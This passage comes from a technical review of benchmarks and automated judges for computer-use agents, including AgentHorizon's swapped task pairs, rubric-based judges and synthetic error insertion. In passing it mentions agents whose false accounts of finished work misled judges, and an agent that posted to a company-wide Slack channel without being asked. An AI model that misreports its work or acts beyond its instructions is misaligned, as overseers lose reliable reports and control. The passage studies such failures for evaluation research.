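The second column differs slightly from the Browserbase results above, which average three runs of the judge. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the first labels marked as successful. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the labels the annotators revised after seeing its output, but in their first labels they agreed with each other noticeably more than with the verifier.

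Many of the changes were probably corrections. People, too, can mistake a methodical run for a correct one, and one annotator described giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". In one run, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the filters correctly and sorted by price, and the annotator accepted the result, but the judge pointed to a cheaper car in the same list. In another run, the agent listed services that no screenshot showed for a UPS location, and the annotator accepted them because they sounded normal.

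The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. The judge rejected about 91 of the 106 runs, so most disagreements were over runs that people had accepted, and an annotator who deferred to the judge would also have changed mostly success labels to failure. To measure deference, the researchers could have shown annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible reasons and counted how many they adopted. Without such a test, the judge's true false negative rate on these runs could lie anywhere between the two figures, or outside them if both sets of labels contain errors. The same uncertainty applies when Rosset and colleagues use the judge to recompute published benchmark scores, which come out lower.

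### Rubrics that adapt to the task

A rubric helps only if it names the requirement that the agent violated. Xiong and colleagues describe a run in which a user wanted the text "Hello, World!" at the top of a note. The agent opened the right note and typed the right text, but put it below a sentence that was already there. Two existing judges, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis, accepted the run, and both reported that the new text was the first line, although the last screenshot showed that it was not.

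Xiong and colleagues' own judge, AdaptRubric, builds its criteria from two parts. The first is a fixed rubric for one of eight kinds of task, such as creating or editing something, deleting, sending a message or changing a setting. A language model wrote these rubrics beforehand from 232 successful and failed smartphone runs. Each lists steps to verify and common pitfalls. The deletion rubric, for example, covers whether the agent removed the right things and all of them.

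The second part is up to two further criteria, or none, which a model writes for each instruction. Each criterion must refer to a word, value or condition in the instruction. This should keep the model from inventing requirements, as happened in the early rubric for the concert task. A vision-language model then receives the combined criteria and up to ten screenshots, and returns a verdict.

In the run with the note, the general rubric alone was not enough, because it led the judge to look for an edit and the requested text. With only the specific criteria, the judge checked the position but misread the order of the lines. It rejected the run only when it had both the rubric and the criteria. This is a single case, and a second attempt with the same criteria might have ended differently.

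The broader test used OmniGUIRewardBench, a collection of 1,409 runs on desktops, phones and websites, 700 of them successful. Xiong and colleagues ran each judge on eight models, with up to ten screenshots per run. The table shows the averages, with the last column calculated from the precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
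| AdaptRubric | 86.8% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 13% |
| ZeroGUI | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 15% |
| OS-Themis | 88.0% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 10% |

Xiong and colleagues report that AdaptRubric's F1 score is 3.6 points higher than the average of the two other judges, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis, and 1.7 points higher than that of ZeroGUI, the stronger of the two. Most of its advantage over OS-Themis comes from accepting more successful runs, while OS-Themis accepted fewer failed ones. The ranking also depends on the model. With Qwen3.6-27B, OS-Themis had the highest F1 score of the three, 89.6% compared with 88.7% for AdaptRubric.

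A more controlled comparison ran AdaptRubric on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with and without its rubrics. The F1 score was 86.6% with both parts of the rubrics, 84.6% with either part alone and 80.7% with neither, so explicit criteria added about six points on that model. However, the collection does not consist of near misses, so the gain on small errors like the misplaced line could be larger or smaller.

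Criteria also cannot make up for missing evidence. When Xiong and colleagues gave ZeroGUI the last ten screenshots of each run instead of the last two, with the same criteria, its average F1 score rose from 76.8% to 84.9%. Precision stayed at 84.9% and recall rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, so the extra screenshots mainly helped ZeroGUI recognize successful runs.

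## Hard cases built from pairs of nearly identical tasks

To create the near misses in AgentHorizon, the test set that Lù and colleagues built, annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical tasks and were recorded carrying out both. Each recording served as a successful run of its own task and a failed run of the other.

### One pair in four combinations

In one case mentioned earlier, the instruction asks for a triangle but the recording shows a pentagon. A pair of tasks that differ only in this shape has two instructions and two recordings, which combine in four ways.

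| | Recording with a triangle | Recording with a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction asks for a triangle | success | failure |
| Instruction asks for a pentagon | failure | success |

The pentagon case is the combination at the top right. The person who drew the pentagon worked competently, so the recording contains no crash or unfinished step to reveal the failure. A judge has to notice that the shape is wrong for this instruction.

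Failures of this kind, in which a recording of one task meets the instruction of a nearly identical one, are called swapped pairs. With all four combinations in the test, each recording appears once as a success and once as a failure. Suppose a judge J ignores the instruction. With I_T and I_P for the two instructions and τ_P for the pentagon recording, it gives the same verdict twice:

J(I_T, τ_P) = J(I_P, τ_P).

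One of these verdicts must be wrong. The same is true for the triangle recording, so the judge gets half of the items right, however well it recognizes finished work. A judge that reads only the instruction also gets half of them right.

Another method takes less work because it uses one recording and changes only the instruction. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* used GPT-5.2 to read part of a successful recording and write an instruction that would be plausible on the same screens but did not match what happened. People then checked the results. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) describes a similar step, called "instruction substitution", and also joins pieces of runs from different tasks. Both projects trained judges on these constructed failures. But if the invented instructions appear only with failures, a judge could learn to recognize their wording instead of comparing them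 with the recording. Recording both tasks prevents this.

The paired design comes from language research. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the makers of a test set change some of its items slightly so that the correct answer changes too. In one example, a true sentence about two dogs in a photograph becomes false when "two" is changed to "three".

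Contrast sets pair test items with slightly altered versions that usually have a different correct answer. They were designed to stop models from succeeding through accidental patterns in the data. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appeared in examples where the second sentence followed from the first, so a model could use the word as a clue. Models scored up to 25% lower on contrast sets for ten existing datasets than on the original items.

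### 6,000 hours for 850 recordings

For many of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues needed about one person-week to write roughly 1,000 changed items. Computer-use recordings take much longer. The professional annotators for AgentHorizon worked without AI on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and used the same software for both tasks in a pair. The median run has 121 steps and the longest has 358. Most tasks involve exactly two applications.

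The company that employed the annotators reported these hours:

| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and recording | 4.00 | 3,400.0 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445.0 |
| Review of failure types | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second-stage review | 1.20 | 1,020.0 |
| All stages | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

The 15 minutes per recording mentioned in the first section were thus only a small part of the reviewing. The company originally estimated 1,960 hours for the whole project, but calibration led to more rounds of review.

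The 850 recordings gave 1,700 candidate items, half successes and half failures. Reviewers removed 327 (38%) of the candidate successes and kept all the failures, leaving 523 successes and 850 failures. The removed recordings presumably did not fully meet their own instructions, which would mean that professionals also often made small mistakes in tasks of this length.

The removals also weaken the symmetry of the design, because 327 recordings now appear only as failures. A judge that could somehow recognize all of these recordings as flawed, without reading any instruction, could reject them and accept everything else. Its balanced accuracy would be

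(100% + 327/850) / 2 ≈ 69%,

instead of 50%. Whether judges actually benefit from this is a matter for measurement, and Lù and colleagues' tests without instructions, described below, suggest that at least one model does not.

### Three types of failure

The annotators sorted the failures by how serious they were and what it would take to repair them.

| Type | Definition | Typical repair | Failures of this type |
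|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The main action or target is not achieved | Repeat the task | 273 |
| Bad side effect | The goal is achieved, but an unrequested action causes cost, risk or exposure | Undo an external action, perhaps with other people's help | 232 |
| Misunderstanding | The work is coherent but misreads a requirement, without external harm | Make a small correction | 339 |

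These counts cover 844 of the 850 failures.

The two failures in a pair can be of different types. For example, one instruction might ask for an update in a project channel, and the other for the same update in both that channel and a company-wide one. A person who posts in both channels under the first instruction causes a side effect, while a person who posts only in the project channel under the second leaves part of the task undone.

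A real item in AgentHorizon records a project-management workflow in the planning tool Trello and the messaging program Slack. It ends with a status update and a post to the organization-wide channel #all-staff. The user had not asked the agent to post there, so the post counts as a bad side effect. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. A judge could easily accept such a run after confirming that the requested work was done, and the same may have happened with the unrequested changelog.

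Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error on a task involving GitHub and VS Code. It rejected a run that was labelled successful. Its stated reason was that the copied repository was in GitHub Desktop's default folder instead of the Documents/repo path named in the instruction. GPT-5.5 accepted the run. Lù and colleagues present this as a judge giving too much importance to a deviation. But if the files were in the wrong folder, the run violated an explicit requirement, and the label would be hard to defend.

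### Which items count as hard

Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for developing their prompts, then divided the other 1,211 by difficulty. Three open models, Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code, each judged these items eight times with tools, giving 24 verdicts per item. Items with 18 or fewer correct verdicts went into the hard part, and the rest went into the simple part.

One model's errors can be enough to make an item hard. If two of the models are right all 8 times and the third is right only twice, the total is 8 + 8 + 2 = 18. The hard part therefore also contains items that some models judge reliably.

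The hard part has 528 items, of which 227 are successes and 301 are near misses. The simple part has 234 successes and 449 near misses. So 49% of the successes were hard by this definition, compared with 40% of the near misses. Unless some of the successes are mislabelled, the three models had at least as much trouble recognizing correct work as catching small errors.

### Judging with and without tools

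Lù and colleagues tested agentic judges in harnesses built for coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A harness is a program that gives a model tools and manages the information it has received. The agentic judge starts with a folder containing the instruction, a list of actions and one screenshot per step, and has to open the files itself. A direct judge instead receives the actions and up to 300 screenshots, each reduced to 512 by 332 pixels. For some models, they also merged four screenshots into one image.

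The table gives results for six of the eleven models. The first three result columns refer to the hard part.

| Model | Type of judge | Successes accepted | Near misses rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | agentic | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | agentic | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
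| Gemini 3.1 Pro | direct, merged | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | agentic | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | agentic | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | direct, merged | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | agentic | 67.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | direct | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | agentic | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 87.5% |
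| Gemma 4 31B | direct | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.5 with tools had the highest balanced accuracy on the hard part. It accepted only 10% of the near misses but rejected 28% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7's errors were split almost evenly between these two types. With this many items, each balanced accuracy has a sampling margin of roughly three to four points, so the ranking of judges with similar scores is uncertain.

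On the simple part, several judges scored above 90%, and the direct Qwen 3.6 27B judge reached 96.0%. More than half of the items in the two parts are simple, so a good judge, even a fairly small open model, can often detect a near miss in a long run.

Gardner and colleagues use a stricter measure, consistency, which counts a group of related items as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. If errors on the hard part were independent, GPT-5.5 with tools would get all four combinations of a pair right with probability

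0.718² × 0.900² ≈ 42%.

For the direct Qwen 3.6 27B, the result would be 33%. The errors are probably related, since a judge that overlooks the shape in one combination may overlook it in the others. The real figures could therefore be quite different.

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.2. With tools, Qwen rejected slightly more near misses but accepted far fewer successes. Of the eight models tested with and without tools, only GPT-5.5 both accepted more successes and rejected more near misses when it had them. Five models accepted fewer successes and rejected more near misses with tools, so part of the effect was a shift towards stricter verdicts.

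Agentic judges can open screenshots at full size, but they open few of them. GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 per run, Claude Opus 4.7 opened 8 and Qwen 3.6 27B opened 6. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum the prompt asked for, and it rejected fewer near misses with tools than without. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and still did no better than its direct version, so opening more screenshots is not enough on its own.

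The harness also affects scores. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% on the hard part in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode. Missing or malformed answers count as errors, but they can hardly explain most of Qwen's low score in OpenHands, because it scored 89.0% there on the simple part.

Agentic and direct judges therefore differ in several ways at once, including image size, number of screenshots, prompt and context management. The difficulty split could also favour direct judges on the hard part, because the hard items are those on which the filtering models, which used tools, often failed. On the simple part, it should favour agentic judges. Since Qwen 3.6 27B did better without tools on both parts and GPT-5.5 did better with them on both, the split is unlikely to be the main reason for either result.

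Tools helped more consistently in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 516 runs from web search, data systems and office software. They raised GPT-5-mini's overall F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. On PowerPoint tasks, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 45.1% to 76.3%.

For the office tasks, however, the researchers repeated the recorded actions on a fresh machine, and the judge could use its tools to inspect the resulting application. It could therefore find new evidence, such as a part of the document that no screenshot had shown. The tools in AgentHorizon only let a judge review an existing recording.

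### Removing the instruction or the screenshots

Lù and colleagues withheld parts of the input from Qwen 3.6 27B to find out what a judge needs. These tests used 524 items, 251 successes and 273 near misses. Three items are missing from the third row.

| Instruction | Screenshots | List of actions | Successes accepted | Near misses accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | all | yes | 246 of 251 | 273 of 273 | 49.0% |
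| no | none | yes | 249 of 251 | 272 of 273 | 49.8% |
| no | last only | no | 215 of 250 | 245 of 271 | 47.8% |
| yes | last only | no | 104 of 251 | 118 of 273 | 49.1% |
| yes | none | yes | 205 of 251 | 181 of 273 | 57.7% |

Without the instruction, Qwen accepted nearly everything, including every near miss when it had the complete recording. It evidently classified the recordings in both groups as showing finished tasks. It also didn't identify the recordings that appear only as failures, though doing so would have raised its score above 50%.

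This control is somewhat blunt, because yes answers on almost every recording cannot show smaller differences. A better control would ask the model which of two recordings looked more complete, or have it score each one.

Qwen did no better than chance when given only the instruction and the last screenshot. Lù and colleagues had removed both the earlier screenshots and the list of actions, and either loss could be responsible, so the result doesn't establish that the last screenshot rarely contains the decisive evidence. Repeating the test with the list of actions restored would help to separate the two explanations.

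Qwen reached 57.7% when given the instruction and the actions but no screenshots. The actions reveal some of the errors, perhaps because they include typed text, but Qwen still accepted 66% of the near misses. The table has no result for Qwen with complete input, so it does not show how much the screenshots would have added on these 524 items. Qwen's scores with complete input come from the hard and simple parts, which are different selections of items.

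### Rejecting a side effect and naming it

Lù and colleagues also asked the agentic judges to name the type of each failure. The table shows how often the judges both rejected a failed run and named the right type.

| Model | Critical mistake | Bad side effect | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 24.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 12.1% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 7.3% | 87.3% |
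| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4% | 5.6% | 74.3% |

A judge counts as wrong here if it accepts the Slack run, or if it rejects the run but calls the error a misunderstanding. The low figures for side effects therefore don't necessarily mean that judges accept most of these runs, although Lù and colleagues connect the figures with judges that find the requested output and overlook the extra action.

GPT-5.5 failed to identify about 176 of the 232 side effects, either because it accepted the failed attempt or because it rejected it but named the wrong error. On the hard part, it accepted about 30 of the 301 near misses. Its balanced accuracy on the simple part was 92.6%, so it accepted at most 15% of the near misses there, or about 66. Together, that is at most about 96 of 750, or 13%. If the rate was no higher on the development items, GPT-5.5 accepted at most about 109 of all 850 failures. Even if all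 109 were side effects, it must have rejected at least 67 of the 176 but named the wrong error.

The types are hard to tell apart because the boundary depends on an action's consequences. To label an error a bad side effect, a judge has to decide that the agent achieved the goal and that its additional action would be hard to undo. A developer who only wants to reject bad runs may not need this distinction. To find out whether judges overlook side effects more than other errors, one would need to know how often they reject runs of each type, however they label the error.

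### Doubts about the labels and the hard part

Lù and colleagues compared the original labels with those from later reviews, which measures consistency between stages of the same process. They did not have two people label the items independently. For *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators separately examined 204 failed OSWorld runs before discussing them. They agreed on the step that caused the failure in 85.8% of the runs and on the broad type of error in 94.6%. Similar figures for AgentHorizon would show how much its failure types depend on who assigns them.

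The design gives the near misses some protection against mislabeling, because the annotators wrote the two instructions to be incompatible. The labels on the successes depend more on the reviewers, who had to notice every small deviation in recordings of more than a hundred steps.

Filtering could concentrate any mislabelled items in the hard part, because a correct verdict on a mislabelled item counts as an error. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a related effect in language tests. They used 18 models, one at a time, to remove easy items from four datasets. In the two datasets with individual annotators' labels, stronger filtering models left more items on which the annotators had disagreed. The choice of filter also changed the tested models' ranking, and a model usually fell several places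 when the filter was based on the same pretrained model.

Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filtering models might make the rankings fairer, but they expect the problem with disputed items to remain. AgentHorizon combines three filtering models, but one of them is a Qwen model, and three of the tested models are also Qwen models.

Judges rank quite differently on the two parts of AgentHorizon. Among the ten agentic judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth on the simple part and second on the hard part. Qwen 3.6 27B was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 on the simple part and more than ten points behind on the hard part. GPT-5.5 may be better at difficult cases, but a judge that makes the same errors as the filtering models would also do well on the simple part and badly on the hard part, because the filter sorted the items by those errors.

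As a check, Lù and colleagues defined the hard part three more times, each time using only one of the three filtering models. The rankings of the judges on these versions were very similar, with correlations (ρ) between 0.963 and 0.975. The choice among the three models therefore matters little for the overall order, but it could still matter for judges with similar scores. In a ranking of ten, three swaps between neighbours would leave a rank correlation of about 0.96. All three models are open models that worked with tools, so the check would not reveal a bias they share.

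### Human recordings in place of agent failures

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a model has none, because they cover only some of the possible changes. In AgentHorizon, the annotators chose which requirements to vary, so they may have missed errors that agents commonly make, such as choosing the option next to the right one or leaving a slider slightly off.

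The recordings also contain no claims by an agent about what it has done. This helps isolate how well a judge compares an instruction with the evidence, but it leaves out the false accounts that misled judges in AgentRewardBench. Nor do the recordings include agents that crash, repeat themselves or gradually lose track of the task, and Lù and colleagues say their results should not be taken to cover such failures.

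Swapped pairs may be easier to judge than some real near misses. Someone asked to draw a pentagon may search for the pentagon tool, draw the shape and save it under a matching name, leaving several signs of the wrong task. By contrast, only one receipt out of twelve was wrong in the invented expense run.

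## Hard cases built by filtering runs and inserting errors

A swapped pair needs two new recordings, which took about seven hours each for AgentHorizon, and it contains only mistakes that an annotator thought of. Other researchers start from existing recordings. They keep the runs on which a judge is uncertain, insert errors into correct recordings, or label the successes and failures of real agents.

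### Runs that leave a judge unsure

Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, the test set of 278 runs on which they compared judges, by filtering a pool of recorded runs. They scored the pool with SeekJudge, using large models from DeepSeek and Google, and kept the runs for which SeekJudge rated both the evidence of success and the evidence of failure as unreliable. They then balanced the remaining runs by length, application and type of task.

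Annotators labelled every run and every step, and checked each label twice. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, then audited the labels and flagged 51 as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12 labels and discarded 7 cases they still disagreed on after discussion. Wan and colleagues also removed cases whose error had the same cause as one already in the set.

The finished set covers 177 applications and contains 98 runs from Android phones, 151 from desktops and 29 from websites. It has 5,634 step labels, or about 20 per run.

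The table compares how well judges assessed whole runs with how well they found wrong steps. CUAJudge and OS-Themis do not normally judge steps, so they used SeekJudge's prompt to find the wrong ones.

| Judge | Model | F1, verdict on the run | Precision, wrong steps | Recall, wrong steps | F1, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 82.2% | – | – | – |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | – | – | – |
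| SeekJudge | DeepSeek and Gemini | 74.9% | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

SeekJudge-9B found a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged had no error. Its step scores are low partly because only about 500 steps, or 9%, are wrong. A judge that flagged every step would have an F1 score of about 16%, while a judge that accepted every run would score about 69% on its verdicts. Relative to these simple strategies, SeekJudge-9B did better at finding wrong steps than at judging runs.

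### Confident mistakes and undecidable cases

The filter removes every run that SeekJudge judged with confidence, whether the verdict was right or wrong. It can therefore exclude near misses, such as a run that looks complete but has one wrong digit, because these can give SeekJudge strong evidence of success and little evidence of failure. AgentHorizon's difficulty split instead compares verdicts with labels, so it counts confident mistakes as hard.

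Wan and colleagues used their own judge, SeekJudge, as the filter, which could have helped or hurt their results. The filter removes SeekJudge's confident verdicts, both right and wrong. If those verdicts are more often right than wrong, the filter hurts SeekJudge's results more than it helps them.

The scores are consistent with this. The area under SeekJudge-9B's ROC curve, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.81 on CUAStepBench and 0.94 on AgentRewardBench. It beat CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini by 5.7 F1 points on CUAStepBench and 14.0 on AgentRewardBench. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the filter may not be the only reason for these gaps.

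Codex also helped build the set on which it was later tested. If all 12 corrections changed labels to match Codex's verdicts, they raised its accuracy from about 75% to about 79%. The corrections may well have been right, since two annotators had to confirm each one. But errors shared by Codex and the first annotator would have gone unnoticed.

This kind of filter can also fail to separate hard cases from undecidable ones, because both can produce low confidence in success and in failure. In a hard case, the recording contains the evidence, but a judge has to find it and read it correctly. A case is undecidable if the evidence is missing or the instruction allows more than one reading.

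The human expert in the table, who had the same material as a judge, agreed with the final labels on 80.9% of the runs and disagreed on about 53. Some of these disagreements are probably the expert's oversights, but others may come from wrong labels or from runs that nobody could decide from the recording. According to Codex, a single screenshot was enough to decide 123 of the runs, so those should be decidable. The other 155 may require evidence from several screenshots, or their recordings may not contain enough evidence.

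A third label for runs whose recording does not show the outcome would help separate the two. A judge could then earn credit for recognizing that the evidence is missing rather than for a lucky guess.

### Rules that turn correct actions into wrong ones

A filter can only select errors that are already in the pool. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used rules to create errors for training a judge that checks each action before the agent carries it out. They extracted correct steps from existing recordings. Each step consisted of an instruction, a screenshot and an action. A program then produced wrong steps in four ways.

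| Error pattern | How the program creates it |
|---|---|
| Operation failure | It puts typing before the click that activates the field, repeats a click, or adds a scroll where the page cannot move further |
| Failure to recover | It inserts a screen from another run that looked similar up to that point, then counts every action except "back" as wrong |
| Mistimed ending | It cuts an unfinished run short and adds the command to stop, or adds further actions after the task is complete |
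| Wrong location | It moves a click from the right control to another one on the same screen |

For the wrong-location errors, software first detected the controls on the screen. Where the recording included a list of interface elements, the researchers kept only detected controls that matched an element closely enough. The measure was

IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either box,

and it had to exceed 0.7. They then divided the screenshot into four quarters and chose at most one wrong control from each.

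This gives varied errors, but most are probably far from the correct target. In the invented expense run, the program could move the agent's click from Harbour East, the correct entry, to a search box or a Cancel button. It would move the click to Harbour West, the entry just below, only by chance, because it picks from all the controls in the same quarter. An early stop can produce a more convincing near miss, for example if the only missing step is saving the file.

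The procedure produced about 150,000 wrong steps and 160,000 correct ones. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label, and Wu and colleagues dropped samples where its judgment conflicted with the label. But for wrong steps, GPT-4o was given the type and cause of the error in advance, so its agreement was not an independent check on those labels.

Some of the altered actions may be harmless. Typing before a click works if the field is already active, and an unexpected window may have a Close button that does the same as "back". Wu and colleagues built their own test set, OS-Critic Bench, from actions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed on real screenshots, not from these synthetic errors. Human experts decided whether the action in each of the 738 items was correct.

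### Errors chosen by a language model

Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, used a language model to create the errors. The model received the instruction, the earlier actions, the current screenshot and the correct action. It chose the most suitable of twelve error types and rewrote the correct action to contain that type of error.

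| Error type | What the agent does wrong |
|---|---|
| Grounding or spatial error | Clicks just beside the right control |
| Visual hallucination | Aims at a control that is not there |
| Observation neglect | Searches for something already visible |
| Parameter vector miscalibration | Scrolls in the wrong direction or not far enough |
| Action-operation misalignment | Describes one action but issues another |
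| Termination misjudgment | Stops too early, omits a requested answer or continues after the goal |
| Procedural prerequisite neglect | Skips a required step, such as selecting a field before typing |
| Semantic error | Misunderstands a word or icon, such as "Sign Up" for "Log In" |
| Constraint neglect | Ignores a stated condition, such as the author's name |
| Action formulation error | Issues a command with invalid syntax or a missing argument |
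| Suboptimal path | Takes many small actions where a direct one exists |
| Timing and latency neglect | Acts before a page or menu has loaded |

Constraint neglect most resembles a near miss, because the action makes sense for a slightly different instruction. Semantic errors and imprecise clicks can also leave a plausible result. Invalid syntax usually causes an obvious failure, and a run that takes an inefficient path may still succeed.

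Lee and colleagues produced 16,000 altered actions and combined them with 16,000 correct ones for training. A second model call filtered out unconvincing errors. To check the labels, three of the authors viewed the original and altered actions, unlabeled, for 50 instances and picked the one they thought was correct. Their majority choice matched the original label in 72.3% of cases and the filter's decision in 76.6%.

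Lee and colleagues consider this strong agreement, but guessing between two actions would give 50%. Correcting 72.3% for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives only about 0.45. Either the authors missed real errors, or some altered actions were as good as the originals. In the second case, a judge trained on those actions would learn to reject correct work.

Still, training on these errors seems to help judges catch real ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent's stated action was to open the Sales menu, but its coordinates pointed to the Catalog icon next to it. An existing judge, GUI-Critic-R1, relied on the description and approved the click. The new judge received the screenshot with a mark at the exact coordinates and rejected the click.

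On 154 web tasks, this kind of checking raised the success rate of an agent running on Qwen3-VL-32B from 13.0% to 21.4%. For an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 30.5% to 35.1%, a difference of about seven tasks. Each result comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

### Defects in the application itself

*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and report faults in applications. It uses 508 defects collected from public bug reports for 61 Android applications, and restores the same starting conditions before every run so that each defect can be reproduced. These defects are not agent errors, but they are a useful test of whether models notice small visual faults.

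Layout defects, such as overlapping or misaligned elements, are especially relevant. In one settings list, two icons were noticeably larger than the rest. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra reached the screen that showed a layout defect in 89.5% of cases but correctly reported the defect in only 46.9%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 92.4% and 43.6%.

Chen and colleagues also built a judge, GUIJudge, to decide whether an agent's report was correct. It finds the relevant part of the run, then compares the screens with written criteria for how the application should behave. The table shows how often judges confirmed correct reports of two kinds of visible defect.

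| Judge | Garbled text or broken icons | Layout defects |
|---|---|---|
| GUIJudge | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 84.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0% | 24.1% |

GUIJudge sometimes mistakes a valid compact layout for a misalignment, and sometimes overlooks a slightly displaced element because the screen still looks plausible. Chen and colleagues call the first error a false positive, because a positive verdict in their study confirms a defect. For a judge of agent runs, the same mistake is a false negative, because it rejects correct work. GUIJudge's scores are consistent with it confirming 24 of 25 correct layout reports and raising three false alarms.

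The written criteria may account for part of GUIJudge's lead over the general models. They come from developers' bug reports and could direct the judge to the right part of the screen. When Chen and colleagues removed the screenshots that showed the evidence but kept the criteria and the agent's report, GUIJudge confirmed no defects. The criteria alone are therefore not enough for the judge to confirm a defect, but the test does not show how much they help it find one.

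### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. Human experts located the step that caused each failure and assigned it to one or more of 11 error types. The researchers used these runs to build GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 test cases. In each case, software replays the original agent's actions up to the error, or up to five steps beyond it. A new agent then takes over and tries to finish the task.

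The table gives the number of labels for each type and how often the agents then completed the task.

| Error type | Labels | Completed after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise click or drag | 105 | 35.2% |
| Action without effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Necessary step missing | 67 | 28.6% |
| Wrong interface element | 64 | 43.1% |
| Wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Wrong file, cell range, column or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
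| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Lack of knowledge | 31 | 22.9% |
| Task misunderstood | 23 | 16.7% |
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Failure to stop | 13 | 11.1% |

OS-Oracle's four patterns cover many of the common error types, including imprecise clicks, wrong elements and actions without effect. But none clearly matches wrong files, wrong values, typing errors, wrong commands, missing knowledge or misunderstood tasks, which account for 201 of the 518 labels (39%). The twelve types used by Lee and colleagues cover more of these types, mainly through constraint neglect and semantic errors.

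Agents rarely recovered after working on the wrong file or cell range. These mistakes may be hard to notice because the work itself looks normal. In one run, the user wanted a report of processor statistics saved to the desktop. The agent entered the right command with the right file name, but the terminal was in another folder, so the file was saved there. In another run, the agent clicked Save in an export window without entering the requested name, "res.png". An altered recording would need a small, specific change to look as convincing as these runs.

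Real errors can also take longer to show. Bu and colleagues asked annotators to mark when the cause of each of 300 failures first became recognizable. In existing training data, most errors were apparent immediately, but many in the agents' runs became apparent only several steps later. The comparison included human demonstrations and a dataset with synthetic errors, but not the data of Wu and colleagues or Lee and colleagues.

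Changing one recorded action cannot reproduce this delay, because the later screenshots still show the results of the original action. A researcher would have to repeat the run on a fresh machine, change one action, and let an agent continue. The later screens, and the agent's comments on them, would then reflect the mistake. GUI-RobustEval can already do this, but it tests whether agents recover from errors, not whether judges notice them.

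### Real runs labelled by people

For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team selected runs from a published collection of OSWorld attempts. The collection covers seven agents in ten configurations, with some agents run under more than one step limit. The team left out tasks that no configuration had completed and tasks that eight or more had completed. They also excluded impossible tasks and runs of 25 steps or more, then balanced the rest by software and outcome. This left 139 successful runs and 133 failed ones.

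This selection controls how hard a task is for agents, which is different from how hard a run is to judge. An agent may fail a moderately hard task by getting stuck in a menu, which any judge can see. The set therefore contains real failures, but the procedure doesn't ensure that many are near misses.

OSWorld already had a state check for each task, but the team used human labels instead. A run counted as a success only if it did what the instruction asked and left no unrequested change that someone would need to undo. Extra clicks with no lasting effect did not count against it.

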